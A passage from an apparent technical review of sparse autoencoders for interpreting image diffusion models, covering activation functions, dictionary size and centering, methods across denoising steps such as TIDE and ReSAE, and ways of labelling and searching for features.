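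In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) avoid the shrinkage with JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Their penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that count the same, so the threshold gets no gradient. To train it, they replace the jump with an artificial slope in a narrow window around the threshold, and the width of that window is another setting to choose.

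In their tests on the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations as well as TopK or slightly better, and people found the features about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better, but JumpReLU's reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions in most settings. For most purposes, the ease of setting k directly probably matters more than these differences.

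### How many features, and how many at once

Surkov and colleagues ran two sweeps on SDXL Turbo, one varying k with 5,120 features and the other varying the number of features with k = 10. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces, rose with both k and the number of features.

They also replaced a block's update with its reconstruction and generated images from 100 prompts. They compared these images with the originals using LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference (lower means more alike). Each entry below gives explained variance in per cent, then LPIPS.

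| Block | k = 5, 5,120 features | k = 10, 5,120 features | k = 20, 5,120 features | k = 10, 640 features | k = 20, 640 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8 / 0.30 | 73.7 / 0.26 | 78.8 / 0.22 | 62.8 / 0.29 | 69.9 / 0.23 |
| mid.0 | 50.8 / 0.18 | 58.8 / 0.16 | 66.5 / 0.13 | 51.5 / 0.18 | 60.0 / 0.15 |
| up.0.0 | 57.2 / 0.20 | 64.2 / 0.16 | 70.6 / 0.13 | 52.5 / 0.19 | 60.9 / 0.15 |
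| up.0.1 | 59.5 / 0.18 | 67.1 / 0.15 | 74.2 / 0.11 | 58.7 / 0.16 | 66.7 / 0.12 |

Starting from a dictionary with 640 features and k = 10, doubling k raised explained variance by 7 to 9 points, and using eight times as many features raised it by 7 to 12. The small dictionary with k = 20 explained less variance than the large one with k = 10 in three of the four blocks, but it preserved the picture better in all four.

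Explained variance is also a poor guide when comparing blocks. The SAEs for down.2.1 explained the most variance, but their reconstructions changed the picture most. This is probably because the block influences the composition, so a small error there can move or reshape whole objects.

A larger k improves the reconstruction because each activation can draw on more directions, but it also gives the reader more to interpret. One block has 256 positions, so describing it for one picture takes up to 2,560 feature activations with k = 10 and up to 40,960 with k = 160, the value Surkov and colleagues later preferred. As k approaches 1,280, the number of dimensions in the activation, good reconstruction becomes trivial because 1,280 independent directions can produce any vector exactly.

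The evidence that individual features also become harder to read comes mostly from language models. Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns explained features less well as k grew. But at larger values of k, single features matched known concepts better, and removing a feature affected the model's output more narrowly. Both measures worsened again at k = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations. Surkov and colleagues' sweeps measured only fidelity, so they can't show at what k features become harder to read in an image generator.

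Making the dictionary larger at a fixed k can improve reconstruction without making the dictionary more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with k = 1 by having a separate entry for each. Such a dictionary would show nothing about what different activations have in common.

### A comparison of 150 dictionaries

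Xu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on image generators, training 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. At layers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 of each model, they tried three families (L1, TopK and JumpReLU) with five input settings. Each dictionary had 18,432 features for 1,152-dimensional activations and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096. The TopK SAEs used k = 64.

The five input settings were:

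- raw activations with the bias starting at zero
- raw activations with the bias starting at the mean
- raw activations with the bias starting at the geometric median
- LayerNorm, which centres and rescales the numbers within each activation
- RMS scaling, which divides all activations by one constant

Besides explained variance, Xu and colleagues measured dictionary utilization, the share of features active at least once in the last 256,000 training activations. They also took 184 features from each dictionary and counted how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 generated images, a share they call coverage. They needed it because their method for finding a feature from a text query relies on example images. These are some of the TopK results:

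| Model and layer | Starting bias | Explained variance | Utilization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro, layer 2 | zero | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Nitro, layer 2 | mean | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | zero | 0.9428 | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Nitro, layer 26 | mean | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| SANA, layer 2 | zero | 0.9956 | 17.7% | 12.0% |
| SANA, layer 2 | mean | 0.9958 | 35.0% | 18.5% |
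| SANA, layer 2 | geometric median | 0.9958 | 97.9% | 47.3% |
| SANA, layer 26 | zero | 0.8527 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| SANA, layer 26 | mean | 0.8537 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Explained variance alone is not enough to choose a dictionary. It is highest at Nitro's layer 2, but the dictionary there is hardly sparse in practice, since only about 276 features are in use and each activation uses 64 of them, nearly a quarter. Just one of the 184 sampled features was active in enough images to count toward coverage.

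The way Xu and colleagues compute explained variance may exaggerate the fit. They pool all the numbers in all the activations, so constant differences between dimensions count as variance. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one near 100 and the other near 0, each with a standard deviation of about 1. The pooled variance is about 2,501, and an SAE that always outputs (100, 0) has a mean squared error of about 1. It scores 0.9996 without capturing any differences between activations. Gao and colleagues instead compare the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the mean activation, and the same SAE would score zero on that measure.

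Centering raised utilization in every matched comparison and hardly changed explained variance. With L1 at SANA's layer 20, starting the bias at the mean raised utilization from 23.7% to 99.7%, while explained variance went from 0.866 to 0.864. RMS scaling can't remove an offset, because it shrinks the average and the variation by the same factor. With TopK, RMS scaling lowered utilization in seven of ten cases. At Nitro's layer 2, even centering left more than 92% of the features unused, which suggests the variation there lies along very few directions, as in Flux. Whitening would likely fix this, but none of the five settings includes it.

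Deeper layers were harder to reconstruct but used more of the dictionary. Layer 26 had lower explained variance and higher utilization than layer 2 in all 30 matched pairs. The trend was uneven between those layers. For mean-centered TopK on Nitro, coverage fell from 75.5% at layer 8 to 52.2% at layer 14, then rose to 97.8% at layer 20.

Centered TopK had the best median coverage, 75.3% when centered on the mean and 72.0% when centered on the geometric median. Mean-centered JumpReLU had only 6.0%, and no JumpReLU dictionary used more than 24% of its features. These results don't prove that TopK is the better rule, because only the TopK dictionaries had an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, and the families also differed in sparsity. Xu and colleagues tuned L1 and JumpReLU toward 64 to 100 active features in short trial runs, but after full training JumpReLU averaged from 51 to 226. At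 SANA's layer 26, mean-centered JumpReLU explained 0.927 of the variance, compared with 0.854 for TopK, but it used 222 features per activation instead of 64.

Xu and colleagues trained each dictionary only once, so some of the gaps may be due to chance, including the large gap between the mean and the geometric median at SANA's layer 2. The benefit of centering is better supported because it appears in both models and across all layers and families. But having more usable features didn't always help with editing. In their steering tests at layer 14, centering mostly improved L1 and JumpReLU but not TopK.

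### Checks before using a dictionary

No single score catches all of these problems, but a few inexpensive checks catch most of them:

- Before training, compute $\gamma$ and the number of directions that carry most of the variation. A large $\gamma$ calls for centering. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening if the effective number of directions is below about 2% of the activation's width, or roughly 23 for the models that Xu and colleagues studied.
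- Measure explained variance on new data, against the error of always predicting the mean. A low score means that the dictionary misses much of what the layer represents. If the score is high only when constant offsets count as variation, the SAE has mostly learned the average activation.
- Put the reconstruction back into the generator and compare the pictures. If objects move or change shape, the missing part of the activation matters, however small it is. Surkov and colleagues avoid this error in their edits by adding features to the original activations instead of replacing them with reconstructions.
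- Count the features that are ever active, and report the size of the sample. When a dictionary fails this check, a few hundred features do all the work, as at Nitro's layer 2. If the count rises a lot with a larger sample, many of the missing features are rare rather than dead.
- Check how often each feature is active, and how many are active at once. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features active on more than 10% of inputs tended to be less interpretable, though fewer than 0.06% of features in a large dictionary were like this. When many features are active almost everywhere, the data probably needed centering.
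- Count the different images in which each feature is active. A feature can be active at hundreds of positions and still come from only one or two pictures, which is too few to tell what it represents.
- Train a second SAE from a different random start. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. A feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of training, and researchers shouldn't treat it as one of the generator's own concepts without further evidence.

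## Covering all the denoising steps

A dictionary that passes these checks at one denoising step may fail them at another, because a layer's activations change as the picture forms.

Yeung and colleagues measured this change in Stable Diffusion 1.5, at the cross-attention layer in the U-Net's bottleneck. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps resemble one another, as do those from the remaining steps, which differ mainly in scale. Activations from nearby steps are highly correlated. When they kept six steps, about ten apart, and predicted each activation by copying the one from the previous kept step, this explained 57% of the variance. A fitted linear prediction explained 67%. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformer and U-Net video generators. Their middle-layer activations settle early and then keep nearly the same direction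 from step to step.

A dictionary trained at one noise level may work poorly at another, but encoding every step separately records the same content repeatedly. If a hat forms at step 12 of 50 and stays, its feature is active at 39 steps, and 38 of those activations add little.

Researchers have tried four approaches:

| Approach | Following a feature across steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse a dictionary trained on one step | same feature at every step | may lack features for content that appears only at other steps |
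| Train one dictionary per step | only after matching features between dictionaries | training and labelling repeat for every step |
| Train one dictionary that takes the step as an input | same feature, with a separate activation at each step | one decoder direction has to serve all steps |
| Encode the whole sequence of steps at once | one activation per feature, with a decoder direction for each step | a much larger autoencoder, which needs the finished sequence |

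Encoding the whole sequence at once has the form of a crosscoder across time. Surkov and colleagues had suggested using crosscoders to study generators with many steps.

### Reusing a one-step dictionary

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on one-step runs of SDXL Turbo, then applied them without further training to each step of its four-step runs. Across 100 images, explained variance stayed high at every step, as it did in SDXL's longer process. They show this as curves without giving numbers in the text, so the size of any loss is hard to state. They used the four-step process for their editing benchmark. Features learned from one-step runs of FLUX.1 Schnell also worked in its four-step runs.

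They also used cosine similarity to compare the feature activations at each step with those at the previous step. The active features settled quickly and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next for most of the process. This is weaker evidence for the dictionary than the explained variance is, because activations at neighbouring steps are already similar, and any encoder gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

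One-step training may work because a one-step generator has to produce the whole image in a single pass. Surkov and colleagues point out that SDXL Turbo's blocks follow much the same order, from composition to style, that many-step models follow over time. A one-step run may therefore contain most of the features that appear across a longer run. Reusing a dictionary from the first step of a 50-step run is a harder case, because that step does only a small part of the denoising.

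The timing of an edit matters even when the dictionary stays the same. Surkov and colleagues added features during different parts of a 25-step run of SDXL. Edits that began later preserved more of the original picture. Features from up.0.1, the style block, started to take effect later than those from down.2.1, the composition block.

### One dictionary per step

The most direct way to study such changes is to train a separate dictionary at each step. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps, using block updates collected for 200,000 prompts from three blocks near the bottleneck. For each step and block, it trained separate SAEs on the runs with and without the prompt, once with k = 10 and once with k = 20. This made 36 SAEs with 5,120 features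 each. Each took up to an hour to train on a single GPU. Covering all 50 steps in the same way would require 600 SAEs.

The first step was the easiest to reconstruct. With k = 20 on the prompted run, the bottleneck SAE explained 63% of the variance at the first step and 57% at the middle and last steps. For the block on the way down, explained variance fell from 61% to 45%. Activations from the run without the prompt were even easier to reconstruct at the first step but predicted the layout less accurately, so choosing the run with the better reconstruction score would have meant choosing the less informative one.

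To predict the layout, Tinaz and colleagues labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active. Then, for 5,000 new prompts, they looked at the most active features at each image position. They assigned the position to a noun from the prompt if the labels of those features were close enough to it in meaning. This gave a predicted outline for each object, which they compared with its outline in the finished picture.

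They scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. At the first step, the bottleneck features reached an IoU of about 0.26. For two outlines of equal size, that means they share about 41% of their area. The denoiser's own estimate of the picture shows nothing recognisable at that point. A match is possible this early because the starting noise and the prompt together largely determine the finished picture, and the denoiser receives both at the first step. A fixed guess that every object fills the centre would also score above zero, so the 0.26 alone doesn't show how much the activations add.

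Accuracy levelled off by the middle step, but some outlines were more precise at the last step. The outline for "church", for example, left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features were active there. Tinaz and colleagues think their predictions at this stage are often better than the automatic outlines they compared them with, so the scores may understate accuracy at that step.

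Tinaz and colleagues also edited the bottleneck activations to test whether the features influence the picture. They divided generation into an early stage (about 20 steps), a middle stage (20) and a final stage (10). They used one dictionary throughout each stage, taken from the first step for the early stage, the middle step for the middle stage and the last step for the final stage.

For layout edits, they tried to move each of ten objects, such as a bee, a book and a dog, into one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. For style edits, they used pictures from 1,000 prompts and added a single feature everywhere. The feature was for a cartoon look, paintings, or sea and sand. They counted a style edit as successful if the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose at all.

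| Stage of the edit | Layout: object in the chosen quarter | Style: CLIP similarity rose | Style: mean change in CLIP similarity | Style: LPIPS from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps the early and final success rates for style.) Layout edits would succeed 25% of the time by chance, so they worked only in the early stage. Middle-stage layout edits distorted the picture or changed what was already in the chosen place. When Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the top left turned into a second book. Style edits worked best in the middle stage. Early ones rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and final ones changed only small details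 of texture.

The comparison between stages isn't quite even, because Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout edits to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one. They needed a large value early on, perhaps because the U-Net's skip connections and the run without the prompt carry information around the edited layer. The middle-stage edits may have failed partly because they were weaker, although the distortions suggest that more strength wouldn't have helped much. The threshold for style edits is also low. An edit that moved the similarity up or down at random would succeed about half the time, so the 69% success rate is not far above chance.

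Using separate dictionaries also makes it hard to match features across steps. No feature in the first step's dictionary is guaranteed to match the middle step's painting feature, so Tinaz and colleagues picked the one with the most similar labels. If the match was poor, an early style edit could fail even if the early activations represented painting.

### One dictionary with the step as an input

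Huang and colleagues avoid the matching problem with TIDE, which has one dictionary for all noise levels at each layer of PixArt. They adjust each activation $x$ to the step $t$ before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and the shift for every number in the activation. Its starting weights come from the part of PixArt that adjusts the model's own activations to the step. TopK encoding then works as usual. The scale can correct for activations that keep their direction but grow or shrink between steps, as many did in Yeung and colleagues' measurements. The encoder multiplies the shift by the same weights as the activation, which gives each feature a different offset at each step, so a feature can be harder to activate early in generation than late.

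The training loss has more parts than that of an ordinary TopK SAE. According to an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues add up the squared error, a penalty for reconstructions that point in a different direction from the activation, a penalty for missing a target sparsity, and a term for consistency over time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temporal}} = \lambda\,\|F_t - F_{t+1}\|^2$$

This last term penalises differences between neighbouring steps. It may make features easier to follow, but it could also blur when they appear. The published ablations don't test it separately.

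Training took 40 hours on eight GPUs. Huang and colleagues found that the step input sped up training and slightly improved the result. With one sixteenth of the image positions, TIDE had a squared error of 0.0102 on new pairs and a cosine similarity of 0.964, compared with 0.0126 and 0.962 for a plain SAE. On the training data, both had a squared error of 0.0025. Both did much worse on new pairs, so more data might have helped more than the step input did.

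They also put the reconstructions back into PixArt and measured FID. The original model scored 7.30, TIDE 7.45 and a plain SAE 7.93. TIDE also followed prompts better than the plain SAE, scoring 0.647 against 0.602 on a benchmark for colours, while the original model scored 0.688. But at block 27 of 28, TIDE did worse, raising FID by 0.34 while the plain SAE raised it by only 0.04. The choice of layer had a much larger effect. TIDE raised FID by 3.19 at block 4 and by 0.04 at the last block, probably because an error in an early block passes through all the later ones.

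The sparsity of these dictionaries makes the scores harder to judge. Huang and colleagues report 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%. If the 5% is the share of features active at once, each activation uses almost 3,700 features, compared with 160 in Surkov and colleagues' preferred SAEs. A good reconstruction is much easier with that many features.

*DifFRACT* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the step input. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from that layer's input. Its transcoders apply the same kind of scale and shift to their input. Without this adjustment, the transcoders for the model's text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

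Lei and Yao adjust the feature activations rather than the input. Their dictionary for four blocks of SDXL gives each feature an offset that depends on the step and is the same in all four blocks, plus a correction for each block. Both start at zero, and a penalty keeps the correction small, so the blocks share most of the adjustment for the step.

In all of these methods, the dictionary still encodes each step separately. Huang and colleagues found that TIDE's feature activations change abruptly around the step where contours form, which roughly shows when structure appears. But a feature active at step 30 may represent something new or something left over from step 12, and telling which requires comparing it with earlier steps.

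### One code for the whole trajectory

Yeung and colleagues treat the activations at one image position across all denoising steps as a single trajectory, so that they can separate new content from old. The simplest design is an SAE trained on one long vector that joins the activations from all the steps. Each feature has one activation for the whole trajectory and a decoder direction for every step. But most of each activation carries over from the step before, so this SAE uses much of its capacity on repeated content.

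Their residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) removes the predictable part first. Let $a_i$ be the normalised activation at the $i$-th of the six steps they kept, numbered from 0 to 5. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, gives a matrix $W_i$ and an offset $b_i$ that predict each activation from the previous one. The residual is what the prediction misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

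One SAE then encodes the first activation and the five residuals together, after a rescaling that gives all six similar weight:

$$z = [\,a_0,\ r_1,\ r_2,\ r_3,\ r_4,\ r_5\,]$$

Suppose an activation is a single number that normally shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step. A hat that appears at step 2 with strength 1 gives the trajectory (0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512). Its residuals are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), because the prediction matches every value after step 2. A feature for the hat now needs only one nonzero entry, whose position shows when the hat appeared.

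For steering, a feature also needs a direction in the original activations. Its decoder direction has six parts, $u_0$ to $u_5$, and the same predictions turn them back into a trajectory:

$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

In the example this turns (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) back into (0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512).

The change to residuals loses no information, but it changes which errors matter during training. Write $a$ for the six activations joined together and $L$ for the matrix that subtracts the predictions, with ones on its diagonal and the blocks $-W_i$ below it. If $\Sigma$ is the rescaling, the training error is

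$$\|\Sigma^{-1}L(a-\hat a)\|^2 = (a-\hat a)^\top M\,(a-\hat a), \qquad M = L^\top\Sigma^{-2}L$$

ReSAE is therefore an SAE on the raw trajectory with a different measure of error. If we ignore the rescaling, a standard SAE on the raw trajectory has an error of 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 = 2.31 when it misses the hat, but only 1 when it misses an earring that appears at the last step. ReSAE has an error of 1 in both cases. Training a standard SAE on raw trajectories thus favours content that appears early and stays.

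Yeung and colleagues trained both kinds on 3.2 million trajectories from 50,000 pictures, with 3,840 features and an average of 50 active per trajectory. The results fit the derivation:

| Measure | ReSAE | SAE on raw trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, raw activations | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Explained variance, residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Explained variance, residuals at the last step | 0.25 | 0.03 |
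| Features with at least three fifths of their change at one transition | 64% | 4% |
| The same share, measured without the linear predictions | 59% | 37% |
| Features that change most at one of the last two transitions | 21% | 3% |

Each SAE does better on the quantity it was trained to reconstruct, so the explained variance doesn't show that either is better overall. The raw version suits questions about what a picture contains at a given step, and ReSAE those about what has just changed. The gap between 64% and 4% exaggerates the difference in timing, because that measure uses the predictions ReSAE was trained with. ReSAE still leads without those predictions, but by much less.

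Some features tied to a particular time are easy to interpret, but others aren't. One early feature was most active in pictures of women, a middle one in pictures of houses with a lawn or driveway, and a late one in pictures of necklaces on display busts. Of eight selected late features, though, the necklace feature was the only one whose top pictures all showed the same kind of object. Six of the eight were active mostly along the picture's border.

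The method also needs many more weights as the number of steps grows. With six steps, the encoder and decoder have about 59 million weights. With all 50 steps and the same ratio of features to inputs, they would have about 4.1 billion, because both the input and the dictionary grow. The predictions add 524 million numbers because every transition and image position has its own matrix, although fitting the matrices took less than one GPU-hour. Since the encoder needs all six activations, it can't compute a code for a picture that is still being generated.

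### Testing whether features show when content appears

To test the timing directly, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four switching times, and compared each switched picture's feature activations with those from the original prompt. They then used a linear classifier to predict the switching time from the difference, a task where chance accuracy was 25%.

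The classifier was right 45% of the time with ReSAE and 31% with the raw trajectory SAE. Earlier switches change the picture more, so the classifier could infer part of the answer from the size of the difference. After Yeung and colleagues removed this size information, accuracy rose to 54% with ReSAE and fell to 27% with the raw version. ReSAE's features therefore carry information about time. But ReSAE's lead depends on the size of the dictionary. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, the two designs performed about equally well.

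They also tried to find the switching time without a classifier, by taking the five features that changed most and checking at which transition those features normally act. This gave the right time in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the raw version, which almost always pointed to the first transition. The 60% comes from the more favourable of two ways to do the test. The analysis they had planned in advance used the classifier's five features instead and was right in only 36% of cases, again compared with 25%. Five features also couldn't show what kind of edit had been made, such as a change of colour or background.

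The same study compared other designs and tested steering. For steering, Yeung and colleagues pushed pictures toward a second prompt and measured the gain in CLIP similarity to it at two fixed distances from the original picture:

| Design | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Steering gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Steering gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 0.184 | 0.337 |
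| SAE on raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| One SAE per step, on residuals | 63% | 42% | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| One dictionary shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 0.106 | 0.204 |
| First-step dictionary reused | not tested | not tested | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| No dictionary | 53% | 39% | 0.139 | 0.319 |

Separate SAEs found the switch most often, as expected, because each of their features belongs to a known step. But they can't follow a feature from one step to the next, which is the reason to accept ReSAE's lower accuracy. A classifier that used the activations directly also did better than one that used all of ReSAE's features, so the case for ReSAE depends on people being able to examine its features one at a time.

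The steering results hardly distinguish the designs. ReSAE's gain of 0.184 has a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.304, which includes every other value in that column. Its only clear lead was over the shared dictionary at the larger distance. Steering without a dictionary also did nearly as well. These edits used the full difference between two sets of feature activations rather than one chosen feature, so they are weak evidence of how well single features steer. For full-difference edits, even a reused first-step dictionary may be good enough.

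Yeung and colleagues repeated the switch test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from class labels. They compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style dictionary with about as many weights. They switched the label at one of three times, so chance was 33%. ReSAE found the switch in 62% of cases with five features and 80% with all features, compared with 54% and 51% for the TIDE-style dictionary.

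But in this test, the overall size of the change predicted the time better than any pattern of features. A classifier that used only the size was 90% accurate for the TIDE-style dictionary and about 85% accurate for ReSAE. Without the size, the two dictionaries did equally well when the classifier used five features, but ReSAE still did much better when it used all of them. On this transformer, ReSAE's full set of features therefore carries more information about timing, but five of them are no more useful than five from a dictionary that takes the step as an input.

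## Finding out what a feature represents

Training gives each feature a decoder direction and a set of activations, but no name. To name a feature, researchers collect the images that activate it most, find the regions where it is active, and describe what those regions have in common. They then need to test the description on images they haven't used yet.

### From strong activations to a label

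The images usually come from the generator. Researchers rank them by how strongly they activate the feature, so they have to reduce each image's map of activations to one number. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at three of the 256 positions in one picture, and 0.2 at every position in another. The first picture ranks higher by maximum activation but lower by average activation, at about 0.12 against 0.2. Xu and colleagues use the maximum, which suits features for small things such as earrings. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the average, which favours features that cover much of the picture, such as a tint.

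The spatial map then narrows down the possible meanings. If the top images all show riders, the map shows whether the feature is active on the saddle, the horse or the grass. But the maps are coarse. Each position in SDXL Turbo's 16 × 16 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 512 × 512 image, which is fine enough to separate a hat from a face but not an eyelash from an eye.

A person or a vision-language model then writes the description. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which concerns image recognition, GPT-5.5 receives the 25 training images that activate a feature most and describes what they share. This method is simple, but it ignores weaker activations. For example, a feature might have activations of 8 to 10 on golden retrievers, 3 to 5 on other dogs and 1 to 2 on brown sofas. The 25 strongest images would all show golden retrievers, so the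 label would mention only that breed.

Language model researchers have had this problem too. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. One remedy is to include examples where the feature is inactive. The text toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate a feature and ten that don't. For images, the most useful negative examples probably resemble the positive ones, such as an image of the same brown cushion without the golden retriever.

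A good label should also let someone predict where the feature will be active. Chiaburu and colleagues turned this idea, which comes from work on language models, into a test for SAEs trained on vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors):

1. Cut each image into a grid of patches and have a model caption every patch.
2. Take the ten images that activate the feature most. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the feature represents.
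3. Give a language model that explanation, along with the captions for the other five images and for five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation of every patch on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The random images can expose a label that is too broad. If a feature is active only on dogs and its label is "animals", the label fits every top image, but the model will wrongly predict high activations for a random picture of a horse. Five random images may not include a horse, so the test works better with more of them. The test also depends on accurate captions, and a small patch of a sleeve may look like a curtain when the rest of the picture is missing.

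Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study and compared it with common measures of SAE quality, including reconstruction, sparsity and the overlap between decoder directions. None of these measures correlated with the score or with one another. A dictionary that does well on all of these measures may therefore have features that people can't describe.

### Labelling features in FLUX.1

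Shabalin and colleagues built an automatic labelling method for an image generator and used it to compare three kinds of feature. They worked at layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, mostly with activations from one-step generation, and compared:

- features from an SAE with 64,000 dictionary entries and k = 64
- neurons from the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately
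- entries from a dictionary built by Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)

ITDA builds its dictionary from training activations instead of learning directions by gradient descent. It approximates each activation using the entries already in the dictionary, and if the error exceeds a threshold, it adds that activation as a new entry. To encode an activation, it searches for a small set of entries whose weighted sum comes close, so it needs no trained encoder. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and each entry traces back to one position in one training image. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size.

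The labelling method used Gemini 2.0 Flash in two steps. Gemini first received a feature's top images with the active areas painted blue, described the highlighted parts of each image, and wrote one description of what they had in common. It then received a single highlighted image with that description and scored how well the two matched, from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to be very critical and to give vague descriptions a low score.

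SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well, and neurons generally scored lower. A few neurons scored extremely high and were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning. Shabalin and colleagues published the scores only as histograms, so it is hard to say how much lower neurons scored.

Manual inspection showed that SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA entries tended to represent colours, textures or regions of the picture. The scores didn't reflect this difference, because "red area" can be as accurate a description as "hat". A feature that is easy to describe can therefore score well even if it isn't useful for editing.

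The judge also had an easier task than the model in Chiaburu and colleagues' test, because it was shown where the feature was active. For a feature active only on dogs, every blue area would fit the label "animals". The judge might reject the label as vague, but it would have no evidence that the feature is inactive on horses.

Shabalin and colleagues reported no control with a random or untrained model. They cite work showing that SAEs trained on language models can seem interpretable even when the transformer has random weights, and they suspect that their own method may pick up simple properties such as colour. Another control would be to give the judge descriptions written for other features. If "red area" often passes for features it was not written for, a good score is only weak evidence that a description captures what is specific to its feature. Without such a baseline, the comparison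 between methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Searching for a feature by text

Someone who wants to make a dress red doesn't need a label for every feature, only a way to find the right one. Xu and colleagues' D-Scope does this with a text search. Text can't be matched to decoder directions straight away, because the denoiser's activations and the text embeddings belong to different spaces. D-Scope therefore uses image patches as the link between them:

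1. Generate a fixed set of images and run the SAE on their activations.
2. For each feature and image, find the position with the highest activation. If it is above zero, cut out the image patch around it.
3. Keep the 64 patches with the highest activations. Leave out any feature that was active in fewer than 64 images.
4. Embed each patch with SigLIP 2, a model that places images and texts in one shared space.
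5. Average the embeddings, giving more weight to patches with higher activations, and rescale the result to length 1.

The result is one vector per feature, called its visual centroid. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation for patch $j$ of feature $i$, $e_{ij}$ is the patch's embedding and $\nu$ rescales a vector to length 1, the centroid is

$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}\Big)$$

To find a feature for "red dress", D-Scope embeds the text and picks the feature whose centroid has the highest cosine similarity to it. This direct search often finds a feature for dresses, since "red dress" is mostly about a dress. The contrastive version subtracts the embedding of "dress" first and searches with what remains:

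$$r = \nu\big(t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\big)$$

For example, suppose the shared space had only two dimensions, one for dresses and one for redness. Let "dress" be (1, 0) and "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling to length 1.

| Feature active on | Centroid | Similarity to "red dress" | Similarity to the difference |
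|---|---|---|---|
| dresses of any colour | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| red things of any kind | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The direct search picks the dress feature, and the contrastive search picks the red one. In Xu and colleagues' steering tests, features from the contrastive search moved the target area closer to the query on average, with every dictionary and generator they tried.

Once the centroids exist, a new query takes almost no compute. The user should check the result by looking at the feature's 64 patches, because the search always returns the closest feature, even if the dictionary has nothing suitable. A centroid can also mislead when the patches are mixed. If half show flames and half show foxes, the centroid lies between the two, and the search may rank the feature high for something orange that neither group represents well. Like most labels, the centroid also depends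 only on the strongest activations.

### Searching with segmentation masks

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, also starts from a named concept but looks for a small set of features rather than one. Baker used the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues had trained on SDXL Turbo. For each of 20 kinds of object, SDXL Turbo generated pictures in various settings, and a segmentation model marked each position in each picture as inside or outside the object.

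The method ranks each feature by how much larger its share of the total activation is on the target object than on the other objects. SAeUron, the suppression method by Cywiński and Deja, uses the same score but averages over whole pictures, so the background counts too. Baker then trains linear classifiers to tell positions inside the object from those outside it, using only the top-ranked features. A binary search finds the fewest features, up to 64, needed to reach 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole dictionary.

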